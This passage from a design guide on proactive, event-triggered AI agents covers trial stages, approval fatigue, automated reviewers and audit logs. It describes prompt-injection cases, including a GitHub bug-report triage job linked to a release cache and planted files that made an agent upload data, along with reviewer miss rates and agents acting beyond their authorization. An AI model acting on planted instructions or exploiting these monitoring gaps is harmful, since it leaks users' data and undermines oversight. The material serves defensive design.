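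The comparison between models and people is indirect, because the models judged simulated runs and the people judged scenarios written to isolate the problem. Nobody gave both the same logs, though that would be an easy experiment. Until someone runs it, a team that uses a model to grade its agent should have ordinary code count the unauthorized actions separately.

Oh and colleagues build on Kraus and colleagues' research on trust in proactive dialogue, which included a simulated user whose trust changes during a conversation. Ratings from real people could make such simulators more realistic, for example by setting how much faster trust falls than it recovers. Ratings from thirty people reading about an imaginary week are only a start, because someone who has relied on an agent for a year may react to a mistake more calmly or much more badly.

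### Feeling less capable

Unrequested help can also be unwelcome because of what it implies. If a colleague rewrites your slides without being asked, you may wonder what was wrong with them. Psychologists use the term self-threat for the feeling that something has cast doubt on your competence or independence.

Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested whether AI help has this effect. In their first experiment, 761 American workers imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Either they asked for help or it arrived unasked, and it came either from ChatGPT or from a colleague called Taylor. These were the average ratings for self-threat, where higher is worse:

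| Helper | The worker asked | Help came unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 |

People found unrequested help more threatening than requested help from both the AI and the colleague, but the difference was three times as large for the colleague. Much of what bothered people about the AI's help also bothered them when they had asked for it.

The second experiment, with 571 workers, compared an AI that offered help and waited for an answer with one that had already drafted the presentation. Workers found the AI that offered first no less threatening than the one that went ahead (2.93 and 2.84). Both were more threatening than an AI that helped when asked (2.47), but the effect was fairly small, at about a third of a standard deviation.

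That result counts against designers' expectation that a polite question makes an interruption acceptable. It may partly reflect the wording, because the AI that asked first also told the worker to upload the data, while the other provided a finished draft. The result also doesn't justify letting an agent send invoices without asking, since an approval step is meant to prevent wrong actions and can do so even if it slightly annoys the user.

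Workers who felt more threatened were also less willing to accept the help or use the AI again. Harari and Amir conclude that self-threat explains part of the resistance to proactive AI. This is plausible, but they varied the kind of help, not how threatened people felt, so people who already disliked the AI may have rated it poorly on everything.

Other experiments had similar results. *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive* (Diebel, Goutier and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people read about a coding assistant. Proactive help lowered their confidence in their own competence, and with it their satisfaction with the system. *The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* (Adam, Diebel and Goutier, 2023) reports that among 199 software developers, help the agent started was threatening only if the agent was more competent than the developer.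 If that result holds up, proactive help from better models could be more threatening even as the models make fewer mistakes.

The type of task also matters. Goutier, Diebel and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks*, found a stronger effect in tasks that people see as part of who they are. Ines, the illustrator, might be glad to be reminded of a forgotten invoice but offended by an unrequested improvement to a drawing. A builder could have the agent start with chores such as invoicing.

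After using an assistant in the experiment by Pu and colleagues, six of the 18 programmers spoke of relying on it too much and losing control of the work. One felt they were "fighting against the AI" over how to plan the program, but didn't mind who typed the code, since many people work on a company's code anyway. Half of the group ended up mostly watching and reviewing while the assistant wrote the code, and several worried that they no longer understood it well enough to maintain it.

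These complaints come from interviews. In the questionnaire, participants' ratings of control didn't differ significantly between the versions. Some participants felt they understood their programs less well, but no one tested whether they did, for example by having them fix a bug afterward without the assistant.

### Running a trial in stages

A team has to run a trial to find out whether its agent will benefit its own people. Harari and Amir propose starting with suggestions only and letting users opt into more later. It makes sense to begin with a silent period before that, in which the agent only records what it would have done. The table gives a possible set of rules with example numbers. A team should choose its own numbers before the trial starts, because it's tempting to change them once people have become fond of the project.

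| Stage | What the agent may do | Go on when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, four weeks | Read, and log what it would have done | Users would have wanted at least a third of its proposals | They would have wanted fewer than one in six |
| Suggestions, eight weeks | Contact the user, but change nothing | Work goes better in weeks with suggestions than in weeks without | Users want at most one of the first 30, or a third of them switch it off |
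| Limited execution | Carry out one kind of action that is easy to undo | It has done this 60 times in a row without a mistake | It acts outside its permission even once, or mistakes take up more time than it saves |

During the silent period, the log of what the agent would have done has to be specific enough to judge. Each entry should include the event, the evidence, the exact message, the recipient and how far the agent would have gone. "Would have reminded Ines about an invoice" isn't enough, because the entry would read the same if the agent had picked the wrong invoice. Bui and Evangelopoulos would also require that a reviewer can trace each proposal back to the files or messages behind it.

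Each user then reviews a random sample of the agent's log every few days, while they still remember what they were doing, and marks what they would have wanted. The sample should include things the agent detected but didn't report. Users should also write down anything they wish the agent had caught, since the log can't contain what it didn't detect.

The lower limit of one in six is the earlier threshold for reminders that save ten minutes when wanted and waste two when not. The limit for continuing is twice as high because people probably judge reminders more generously when they review a list at leisure than when they are interrupted. The agent reads everyone's mail even while it is silent, so the team needs their agreement before this stage begins.

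The suggestion stage needs a comparison, which both field studies of programmers lacked in some way. The simplest is to pick four of the eight weeks at random for each person and allow suggestions only in those weeks. In the other weeks, the agent should have the same access but wait to be asked, so that the trial measures the effect of the agent's initiative, not of its access to files.

Randomizing the weeks works even for one person. Ines could draw from a hat which four of eight weeks will have suggestions, and note each Friday how much she got done and how often something slipped. If all four weeks with suggestions turned out better than all four without, luck alone would produce that result in only one of 70 draws. A smaller difference would be hard to tell from chance, so a team should combine results from as many people as it can.

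For each suggestion, the agent should log whether the user accepted, edited, postponed or dismissed it. Bui and Evangelopoulos want it to learn from all four responses, since a postponed suggestion may have been right but badly timed. During the trial, though, it's better to keep the agent's rules fixed, or the team won't know which version it has tested. Some users accept advice they don't need, so the team should ask users about a sample of accepted suggestions a few days later.

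If an agent's suggestions are right one time in six, there is only about a 3% chance that one or none of 30 will be right. An agent that does this badly is probably below the one-in-six limit, and there is little point in continuing the trial. Al Awad and colleagues report that developers found code completions distracting when they accepted fewer than about 10% of them. A completion takes a fraction of a second to ignore, so the limit should be higher for messages that someone has to open and read.

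The results have to include everyone who started the trial, even those who switched the agent off in the first week, because they are the most likely to know what is wrong with it. Every couple of weeks, the team could also ask each user to explain or change something the agent had helped with, this time without using the agent. This would show whether people are losing track of their own work, which none of the published studies measured.

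**Limited execution.** The first action should be one that the user has explicitly delegated and can undo alone, and that would do little harm if it went wrong. For Ines, this might be filing receipts. If a correctly filed receipt saves her two minutes and a misfiled one takes twenty minutes to find, she breaks even when one in eleven is misfiled. Sixty correct actions in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is below about one in twenty. Someone has to check all sixty, since a misfiled receipt can easily go unnoticed.

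The rule for unauthorized actions is much stricter because these actions also weaken the user's trust in the agent's limits. Suppose the agent files a receipt and then, unasked, emails the shop about a missing one. The email may be sensible, but Ines can no longer assume that the agent is unable to send one. The agent should go back to making suggestions until the team has found out how it was able to send the email and blocked that in code.

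## Protecting an agent that strangers can trigger

In a trial, the mistakes are the agent's own. Once Ines lets her assistant start a run whenever an email arrives, other people can cause mistakes too, because anyone with her address can start a run. Her address is on her website so new clients can find it.

Someone using a chatbot chooses when to ask and what to ask, and would probably notice if it offered to send their tax return to a stranger. When an email triggers an agent, the sender chooses the time, which could be four in the morning, and writes part of what the model reads, with no user there to notice if the agent does something odd.

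The sender of an email can attack the agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The model receives Ines's instructions and the email in the same text, so it has to distinguish her instructions from what other people wrote, and it sometimes fails.

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) calls agents like OpenClaw "insecure by default" because they combine untrusted input, autonomous action, extensions and privileged access to a computer. *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026), an announcement on the OpenClaw project's own blog, reports that IT departments in most organizations ban such agents by default.

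### Starting, steering and flooding

Starting a run is usually harmless. The trigger exists so that messages like the publisher's "off to the printer!" can start one.

An outsider can steer an agent, meaning change what it does during a run, without triggering the run. For example, a client could plant a sentence in a shared document that the agent will read in its next scheduled review. Replacing the email trigger with a schedule therefore stops strangers from choosing when the agent runs, but not from steering it. If the agent copies the sentence into its memory, it will read it again in later runs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* lists this as a growing risk for scheduled and long-running agents.

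Flooding means sending so many events that the agent becomes expensive or useless. At 20,000 tokens per email, 5,000 emails overnight would use 100 million tokens. An hourly limit on runs limits the cost and also stops accidental loops. But if the program drops events above the limit, a stranger can use up the limit and keep a real client's email from getting through. A better design gives unknown senders their own small allowance and leaves the excess waiting in the event inbox.

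Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" if the victim doesn't have to open a link or a file. Such an attack may still depend on the victim if the assistant runs only when asked a question. A planted email, for example, has no effect on the assistant until the user asks for something like a summary of the week's mail and the assistant reads the email to prepare it. If the arrival of an email starts the run, the attacker doesn't have to wait for a question. The term covers both cases, so anyone who reads about a zero-click attack on an assistant should check which one happened.

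### A bug report that could reach the release system

Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes a serious weakness in an event-triggered agent. Cline makes a coding agent that developers can install from npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. On December 21, 2025, the company set up an automatic job to sort bug reports filed on GitHub. Any GitHub user could start the job by opening a report. Claude then analyzed the report and could run commands on the temporary machine that hosted the job.

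The job could read Cline's code but not change it, and it could write to bug reports. But it shared a cache, a store of files that jobs reuse to save time, with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. Someone who got Claude to run malicious commands could leave altered files in the cache, and the release job, which had access to the publishing credentials, would then load them.

Security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and reported it privately on January 1, 2026. In a statement listed by the AI Incident Database, Khan describes testing it on a copy of Cline's repository, not the original. Cline didn't deal with the report until Khan made the weakness public on February 9, 39 days later. Cline then removed the job within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The page Cline used to check its work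 showed no active tokens.

Eight days later, someone used that token to publish an altered release of Cline's command-line program. The program itself was unchanged, but installing the release also installed OpenClaw. The release was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. According to Cline, the release contained no malicious code and nobody obtained user data.

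How that person got the token is less certain. The blog post that LWN quotes states as fact that they used a planted bug-report title. Cline confirms that the weakness existed and that someone used an exposed token, but doesn't explain how they obtained it. *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, an analysis by the security company SafeDep, notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method.

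The design was a mistake however the token leaked. Cline now considers its setup "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access," meaning that any of them could run commands on the job's machine. It removed the AI sorting job, giving up whatever time it saved, and will limit future automation to reading, not running commands. Its release jobs no longer use the cache, and it no longer keeps long-lived npm tokens. When it cancels a credential, it now tests that credential instead of relying on a list.

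Anthropic has described two cases involving products that people start themselves, rather than agents triggered by events. In the first, a malicious file in a user's work folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent could contact only approved addresses, but Anthropic's own service was one of them. If the agent had started automatically whenever a file arrived in the folder, the attacker wouldn't have had to wait for the user to give it a task.

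The second case was an authorized exercise in February 2026. A researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee to give Claude Code a prompt containing a request to send out the employee's cloud credentials. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. When the researcher's team later discussed the prompt on Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. Those agents might read the prompt without anyone pasting it, so the team added a unique string of characters to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

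### Checking each run before switching it on

A builder can look for weaknesses of this kind before an agent goes live. The first step is to list who can cause each trigger and what they can write. For Ines's assistant, the list might look like this:

| What starts the run | Who can cause it | What an outsider can write |
|---|---|---|
| An email arrives | Anyone with her address | The whole message and its attachments |
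| A calendar invitation arrives | Anyone, if her calendar adds invitations automatically | The title and description |
| The bank reports a payment | Anyone who pays her, or anyone who can fake a report if the program doesn't verify it | The payment reference |
| It is four o'clock on Friday | Nobody outside | Nothing, unless the job reads mail or shared files |

The next step is to separate the event's contents from the instructions. The program can label an email as untrusted, but the model may still follow instructions in it. A stronger method uses two model calls. The first call, which has no tools, reads the email and fills in a form with the job number, whether the client has accepted the drawings, and the date. Ordinary code then checks that the job number exists and that the date is possible. The second call, which has tools, receives only the form.

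The form mustn't have a free-text field such as "summary," because planted instructions could pass through it. Anthropic also warns that a main agent may trust such a report more than the original text because another of the company's agents wrote it. However, a strict form leaves things out. If a client accepts the drawings but disputes the fee, neither "yes" nor "no" is accurate, so the form should also have an "unclear" option that sends the email to Ines.

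Code should also check the model's tool calls. Microsoft advises developers using its Agent Framework to treat the values a model supplies to a tool as untrusted input and compare them with a list of permitted values. For example, a hook could check each email's recipient against a list of Ines's clients and block any other address.

The third step is to check whether a single run combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out, the three conditions Willison (2025) describes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An attacker who steers an agent with all three can make it find private data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three prevents this. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend counting them before the run starts, and note that the job often requires one of them. For example, an agent that reviews strangers' code has to read untrusted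 text, so the builder has to remove its access to secrets or to the network.

| Run | Untrusted text | Private data | Way to send data out | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer client emails | Yes | Yes | Yes | Save the replies as drafts for Ines to send |
| Find out how late publishers usually pay | Yes, on web pages | No | Yes, through searches | Keep her mail out of the run |
| File emailed receipts | Yes | Yes | No | Keep the originals, since a receipt could still go missing |
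| List old drafts that Ines wrote | No | Yes | No, it reports only to her | None needed |

Limiting the assistant to replying only to the sender wouldn't make the first run safe, because in that run the attacker is the sender and would receive the reply.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" is a stricter version of this check. It allows an agent at most two of three abilities in a session: processing untrustworthy input, reaching sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. The receipts run passes Willison's check because it can't send anything out, but fails Meta's because it moves files. Meta's is the better choice for someone whose agent could delete a year of accounts, since it covers damage as well as the theft that Willison's is about.

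If a job needs all three properties, Meta recommends limiting one of them. For an agent that makes reservations, that means asking a person to confirm each action and letting the agent visit only web addresses from trusted sources, not ones it has built itself. For a research assistant that has to send requests across the web, it means restricting the private data the browser can reach.

Applying Meta's rule to each run separately can miss a problem, as Cline's case shows. The sorting job read untrusted text and could write to bug reports, but had no secrets. The release job had secrets and could publish, but read nothing from strangers. Each job would have passed the rule, but together they had all three properties because the sorting job could write to a cache that the release job read. A builder should therefore treat two runs as one if anything passes between them unchecked, whether through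 a cache, a shared folder or the agent's own memory.

Asking a person to approve the agent's actions is the weakest remedy, because people stop paying attention. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of its permission requests. If a stranger's email triggered the run, the approval request should at least show who wrote the email, what the agent would send, and where it would send it.

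### How often a model can resist

A good model will usually ignore planted instructions, but not always. On a benchmark of such attacks from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts. When they could make 100 attempts and adapt them, they succeeded in 5 to 6% of cases. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which may do better.

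The second figure is more relevant for an agent that strangers can start, because an attacker can try again just by sending another email. Many separate attackers are a problem even if each tries only once. If a company's agent receives 1,000 hostile emails a year and each has a 0.1% chance of working, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. The separate allowance for unknown senders also helps, because at ten runs a day, 100 attempts take ten days, and Ines might notice them in that time. But a new client may have to wait until the next day for a reply.

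### Five defenses around the model

OpenAI also runs persistent agents for its own work. *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* lists the defenses the company combines: trusted control services, sandboxing, automatic review, a separate identity for the agent, and observability. Other work by OpenAI and Anthropic gives some idea of how well each defense works and what its drawbacks are.

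**Trusted control services** are the programs that start runs, hold credentials and enforce limits. They work best where the model's commands can't reach them. In OpenAI's Agents API for developers, a managed control program sends each tool call to a separate sandbox and gets the result back. AI News, a trade publication, explains that this keeps credentials out of the place where the model's code runs, so a planted command can't steal them. This argument is based on the design rather than a measurement, but it is strong because code can't reveal a password it never had. An agent steered by a planted command could still misuse a credential by asking the control program to send an email from Ines's account, and the program would do so unless a rule forbade it. The drawback of this design is mostly extra engineering, because somebody has to build a safe connection for each service.

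A sandbox limits the harm an agent can do if an attacker steers it. OpenAI gives each dot its own computer. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code lets the agent read files and write inside the work folder, but blocks network access by default. This sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, though that figure doesn't measure how many attacks it stopped. With fewer requests, people may read the remaining ones more carefully.

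Isolation has drawbacks. Early versions of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the agent couldn't help the user find out why. Companies' security software also couldn't monitor what happened inside it. Approving an address also approves everything the agent can do there, which is how the files could leave through Anthropic's own service. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token.

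**Automatic review** has been measured more directly than the other defenses. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, described earlier, blocked 99.3% of the artificial planted-text attacks, but the share fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues also counted destructive deletions and tampering with data. They attribute most of the additional misses to cases that weren't serious enough to block, a judgment that researchers often shared. People and AI systems that deliberately attacked the reviewer found ways to mislead it.

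The reviewer reduces the agent's usefulness only slightly. It rarely refuses a request, and Codex stopped for a person about 200 times less often with it than with manual approval. Anthropic's equivalent for Claude Code blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of actions that exceed what the user authorized. Both companies measured coding agents, and it may be harder to judge whether an email to a client is suspicious than whether a command is.

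Text that misleads one language model may well mislead another, so the model and the reviewer may not fail independently. If a patient attacker gets past the model 5% of the time and past the reviewer 0.7% of the time, independent failures would let the attacker past both in only about one case in 3,000, but the actual rate could be higher.

Giving an agent a separate identity makes it easier to tell afterward whether the agent or its owner did something. The password manager company 1Password describes a customer who first installed OpenClaw on their main laptop, was alarmed by how much it could access, and moved it to a separate computer with its own email address and password account, "as if it were a new hire." For each session, Claude Cowork gives its virtual machine a token with reduced access, which Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user's own login.

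None of these sources measures how much harm a separate identity prevents. A separate identity makes an agent easier to cut off, provided that somebody checks that canceling its access works, which Cline failed to do. It also makes the agent less useful, because the agent can read only what people share with it. If Ines forwards job emails to her assistant's own mailbox, strangers who write to her main address can't trigger the assistant, but it will miss any acceptance she forgets to forward.

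**Observability** means recording what the agent does in enough detail for people to notice trouble and investigate it. Logs don't stop an attack and may not reveal one. Anthropic notes that when planted text gets an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized request. It therefore prefers to inspect what a tool returns before the model reads it, although this slows the agent down and doesn't catch everything.

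Someone also has to read the logs. In its account of running Codex safely, OpenAI describes an AI agent that examines suspicious activity and passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether it was an attack, an honest mistake or normal behavior. That agent may also read text written by an attacker, so a builder should check it against the same three criteria. It needs access to the logs and a way to report to the security team, but it doesn't need to send anything to anyone else.

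## Supervising an agent that starts its own work

When Ines asks her assistant to bill the publisher, she can check the result against her request, and she is there to notice if it opens the wrong contract. The work ends once the invoice goes out.

A run that starts at three in the morning under the instruction "keep my finances tidy" lacks all of this. If the assistant spends the night comparing insurance premiums, Ines can't easily judge the result, because she never had one in mind and nobody watched the assistant work. Finances can always be tidier, so it may start on something else the next night.

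Supervisors have five main ways to oversee an agent that starts its own work. They can approve actions before the agent takes them, read notices afterward, check a sample of runs, have software monitor every run, and make standing instructions expire unless someone renews them. All five take people's time, though in very different amounts.

### Approving actions beforehand

Suppose a small company's agent runs 40 times a day and asks for three approvals each time. At 30 seconds per approval, someone spends an hour a day on them. Thirty seconds is enough to read a recipient and an amount, but not to open the contract and check that the amount is right. If a proper check takes two minutes, the 120 approvals take four hours, or half a working day.

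Anthropic has run into this limit itself. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents were working six times as many hours as employees, and that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees have responded by building tools to see what their agents are doing. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. Agents that start their own runs would add to this load.

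Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, connects these findings with the idea from 1980s safety research that automation gives people a different kind of work, not simply less of it. Hochstein also points out that the Anthropic paper doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. Keeping a proactive agent busy often doesn't matter. Ines loses nothing if an invoice waits until after breakfast, but a supervisor who hurries through approvals to keep an agent working may approve something they should have rejected.

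People do seem to hurry through approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of haste, because most requests are for harmless commands and deserve approval. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled test in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a second model that checks the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

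Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. But someone with 120 approvals a day could pass 50 in the first half of the workday.

A tired reviewer also adds little to an automatic one. The testers refused 6 commands that the automatic reviewer allowed, so requiring both to approve a command would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic was making the case for its new default, and the testers had nothing of their own at stake, so people guarding their own accounts may well do better.

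Browser makers had the same problem years earlier. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites a 2013 study of 25.4 million browser warnings by Akhawe and Felt, in which Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of the warnings about a site's security certificate. Firefox users clicked through only about a third of the equivalent warnings, which suggests that how a warning looks and works affects whether people ignore it.

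What the agent asks about also matters. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but a plan also shows what the agent is trying to achieve, which a single command often doesn't. Suppose 36 of the 40 daily runs only prepare material, and each of the other four presents one complete plan that takes five minutes to check. The reviewer then spends 20 minutes a day instead of an hour, and has time to read each plan properly.

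### How people supervise agents in practice

Many users no longer approve each action. In June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own exceptions for shell commands, and most of them had at least one broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The technology news site The Decoder, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study, says new users approve about 20% of sessions automatically, and the share rises with experience.

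Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, interprets this as a deliberate change of strategy, from checking each action in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is reasonable when the user is present while the agent works, but it fails when the agent runs overnight and nobody is there to step in. Builders therefore can't assume that users who give a proactive agent more freedom will make up for it by watching more closely.

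The makers of coding agents have since moved most approvals from people to software. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists automatic review as the default in current versions of Claude Code. Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Cursor, which makes a competing coding agent, reports that about 7% of chats in its equivalent mode interrupt the user at all.

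### Agreeing with the agent

A reviewer who reads every proposal carefully may still just agree with it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine recommends. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) measured something close to it in 50 professional analysts, who studied a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to extend or end a policy. At four points the analysis could reasonably go either of two ways, and a coin flip the analysts didn't know about determined which one the agent favored. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's preference also made them 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken.

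Afterward, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Both options were defensible, so the experts weren't wrong to follow the agent, but its preference was arbitrary and they mostly let it decide. Ines is in a similar position when her assistant tells her, "This invoice is three weeks late, so I recommend sending it today." As a precaution, the assistant could show her the contract and the draft first, and display its recommendation only after she has decided. This takes longer, so it makes sense only for a few important decisions, and it needs testing. The experiment also suggests that asking people later why they approved something is a poor way to find out how much the agent influenced them.

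### Notices and samples

Reading a notice after the fact takes less time than approving an action. Forty notices a day at ten seconds each take less than seven minutes. But a notice helps only if the user can still undo the action when they read it. For example, the program can hold the night's outgoing emails until ten in the morning so that Ines can cancel them over breakfast. The notice should also be specific enough for her to check, unlike "I took care of the publisher."

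In Sequoia Capital's recorded talk, Harrison Chase describes a software feature called "time travel" that lets a user go back further, for example to step 10 of an agent's 100 steps, change something, and have the agent continue from there. This restores the agent's earlier state but doesn't undo its actions in the outside world. If the agent emailed the publisher at step 40, returning to step 10 doesn't unsend the email.

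Sampling takes even less of the supervisor's time. An agent with 40 runs a day makes 1,200 in a month. Checking a random tenth of them at three minutes each takes six hours, compared with 30 hours for the approvals. If 1% of the runs go wrong, there are 12 bad ones that month. The reviewer has a 90% chance of missing any particular bad run, but about a 72% chance of catching at least one of the 12 (1 − 0.9^12).

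This sampling is likely to show that an agent makes mistakes, but it misses most of them, because the reviewer sees an average of only 1.2 of the 12 bad runs. The 72% also assumes that the reviewer always recognizes a bad run. A reviewer who recognizes only half of them has a 46% chance of catching at least one. If the reviewer finds no errors in a sample of 120, that only shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 2.5%, which could still mean up to 30 bad runs a month.

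The reviewer can find many more bad runs by checking all the riskiest runs and a random sample of the rest. Suppose 60 of the 1,200 runs send something to an outsider, and those 60 include half of the bad runs. Checking all 60, plus a random 60 of the others, finds an average of 6.3 bad runs in the same six hours. The random sample is still worth keeping because it can catch errors in runs that nobody thought were risky.

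### Checking what the agent didn't do

Reviewing a sample of an agent's actions won't reveal the invoice it overlooked. When OpenClaw's self-check finds nothing to report, the user sees nothing, but Ines would also see nothing if the assistant had wrongly dismissed the invoice or stopped running last Tuesday. The program should therefore log every check, including those that find nothing, and a separate program should warn her when an expected check doesn't happen.

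The supervisor then has to review a sample of the times the agent stayed silent too, but most of those silences are correct, so a purely random sample finds few mistakes. In the ten-day example used earlier for testing, the agent stayed silent 860 times, and five of those silences were missed opportunities. A random sample of 50 silences has only about a one in four chance of including any of the five.

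A reviewer can find them faster by starting with the cases where the agent came closest to notifying the user. The reviewer can also work backward from problems, such as every late payment or missed deadline that month, and check whether the agent had the information and what it did with it. Ines could also plant a test case, such as a fictitious client who accepts a job from an email address she controls and is never billed. If the assistant doesn't mention the missing bill within a week, she knows it overlooks some unsent invoices.

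A company can test its human reviewers in the same way. Adding a harmless imitation of a dangerous request to the queue once a week will show whether they do better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment.

### Monitoring by software

Software can check every run, but people won't keep doing that for long. If nobody requested the run, though, the software may have no request to compare the agent's actions with. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer that sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's own explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. The reviewer treats anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

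Anthropic also tried showing the reviewer only the tool calls. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. When an event starts the agent, there is no user request for the reviewer to check against. A builder can partly make up for this by giving the reviewer the exact text of the standing instruction, clearly separated from the contents of the event.

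This works poorly if the instruction is vague. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized that an action was dangerous but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

The 17% miss rate given earlier for this reviewer comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate for such cases could be from about 9% to 30%. An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a significantly higher rate on tasks that left the scope of the user's permission unclear, particularly because the reviewer didn't monitor some file edits. Willison notes that even the 89% block rate from the experiment with paid testers leaves 11% of dangerous commands unblocked.

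Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose how to run their sessions, so some of the difference may come from the users or their tasks, but the result is consistent with the experiment.

Authorization is harder to judge when an agent passes part of its work to another agent. The second agent receives the first one's order where it would normally find the user's request, so everything it does looks authorized. Anthropic therefore checks the order when the first agent gives it, while the reviewer can still see that it came from the agent rather than the user. Anthropic checks again before the second agent returns its results.

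If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code asks the user what to do. If it has no way to reach a user, it ends the run. This is safer, but it leaves the job unfinished, and the user may not find out until the next morning.

*Approval is not oversight* (2026), an opinion piece by the software company Unless, argues that supervisors should largely replace approvals with limits set in advance and enforced by the system, plus a record of what happened within them. The evidence on approvals supports this for small, repeated actions. But people can't set a specific limit for a situation they haven't foreseen, and an agent that finds its own work will encounter such situations. Anthropic has an incentive to promote automatic review, yet it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

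### Renewing standing instructions

A standing instruction can keep starting runs long after the reason for it has gone. 1Password criticizes companies for securing agents like ordinary apps, with a familiar consent screen and a one-time approval. An app with access to a mailbox does much the same thing with it every day, but an agent may later find a new use for it.

A renewal should show the user what the instruction has led to, because people will probably click through a bare "Keep this instruction?" like any other request. If Ines has told the assistant to bring her the invoice whenever a client accepts a job, it could report that this instruction started 31 runs in three months and led to 22 invoices. It could also show the two strangest cases and list any unused access so that she can withdraw it. Reviewing a dozen instructions every three months, at five minutes each, takes four hours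 a year.

If Ines ignores the renewal request, the instruction shouldn't disappear, since she may be relying on it to remind her about tax deadlines. It would be safer for the assistant to go back to suggesting actions until she answers.

### What to record

All of these checks depend on a record that lets someone reconstruct why the agent did something. An ordinary log of tool calls isn't enough, because it might show that the agent emailed the publisher at 4:41 p.m. without showing why it thought it should. A record of one action by Ines's assistant could look like this:

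| Entry | Example | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The publisher's email of March 3, 2:02 p.m., with its identifier | Program |
| Standing instruction | "Bring me the invoice whenever a client accepts a job," given on January 6, not changed since | Program |
| Evidence read | The email, the signed contract, job 118 and its draft invoice | Program |
| Alternatives rejected | Leaving it for Friday's list, because the publisher closes its books on Thursday; sending it unasked, because Ines hasn't permitted that | Model |
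| Proposed action | Send the corrected invoice for €1,200 to the publisher's accounts department | Program |
| Approval | Ines, at 4:40 p.m., after having the invoice open for 50 seconds | Program |
| Result | Email sent at 4:41 p.m.; no delegated jobs; Ines can correct the invoice but not recall it | Program |

Ordinary code should write as much of the agent's record as it can, because code copies the facts as they are. Only the model can report which alternatives it rejected, and its report may be wrong or made up afterward. The program should at least require this report before the model acts, so that the model can't adjust its reasons to fit the outcome. The agent also shouldn't be able to change the record later.

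If the table shows that the trigger was an email from a stranger, a security team can start by investigating that email. Ines can compare the action with the instruction to see whether the agent overstepped or the instruction needs rewriting. The 50 seconds she had the invoice open give some idea of whether she reviewed it before approving, although she may have been on the phone for most of that time.

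A detailed audit log reduces privacy. If it copies every email the agent read, the editor's illness is recorded in the log as well as in the mailbox. Storing only each email's identifier avoids this, but the evidence is lost if Ines deletes the email. A reasonable compromise is to copy only the sentences the agent relied on and delete those copies after a fixed period.

### Stopping the agent

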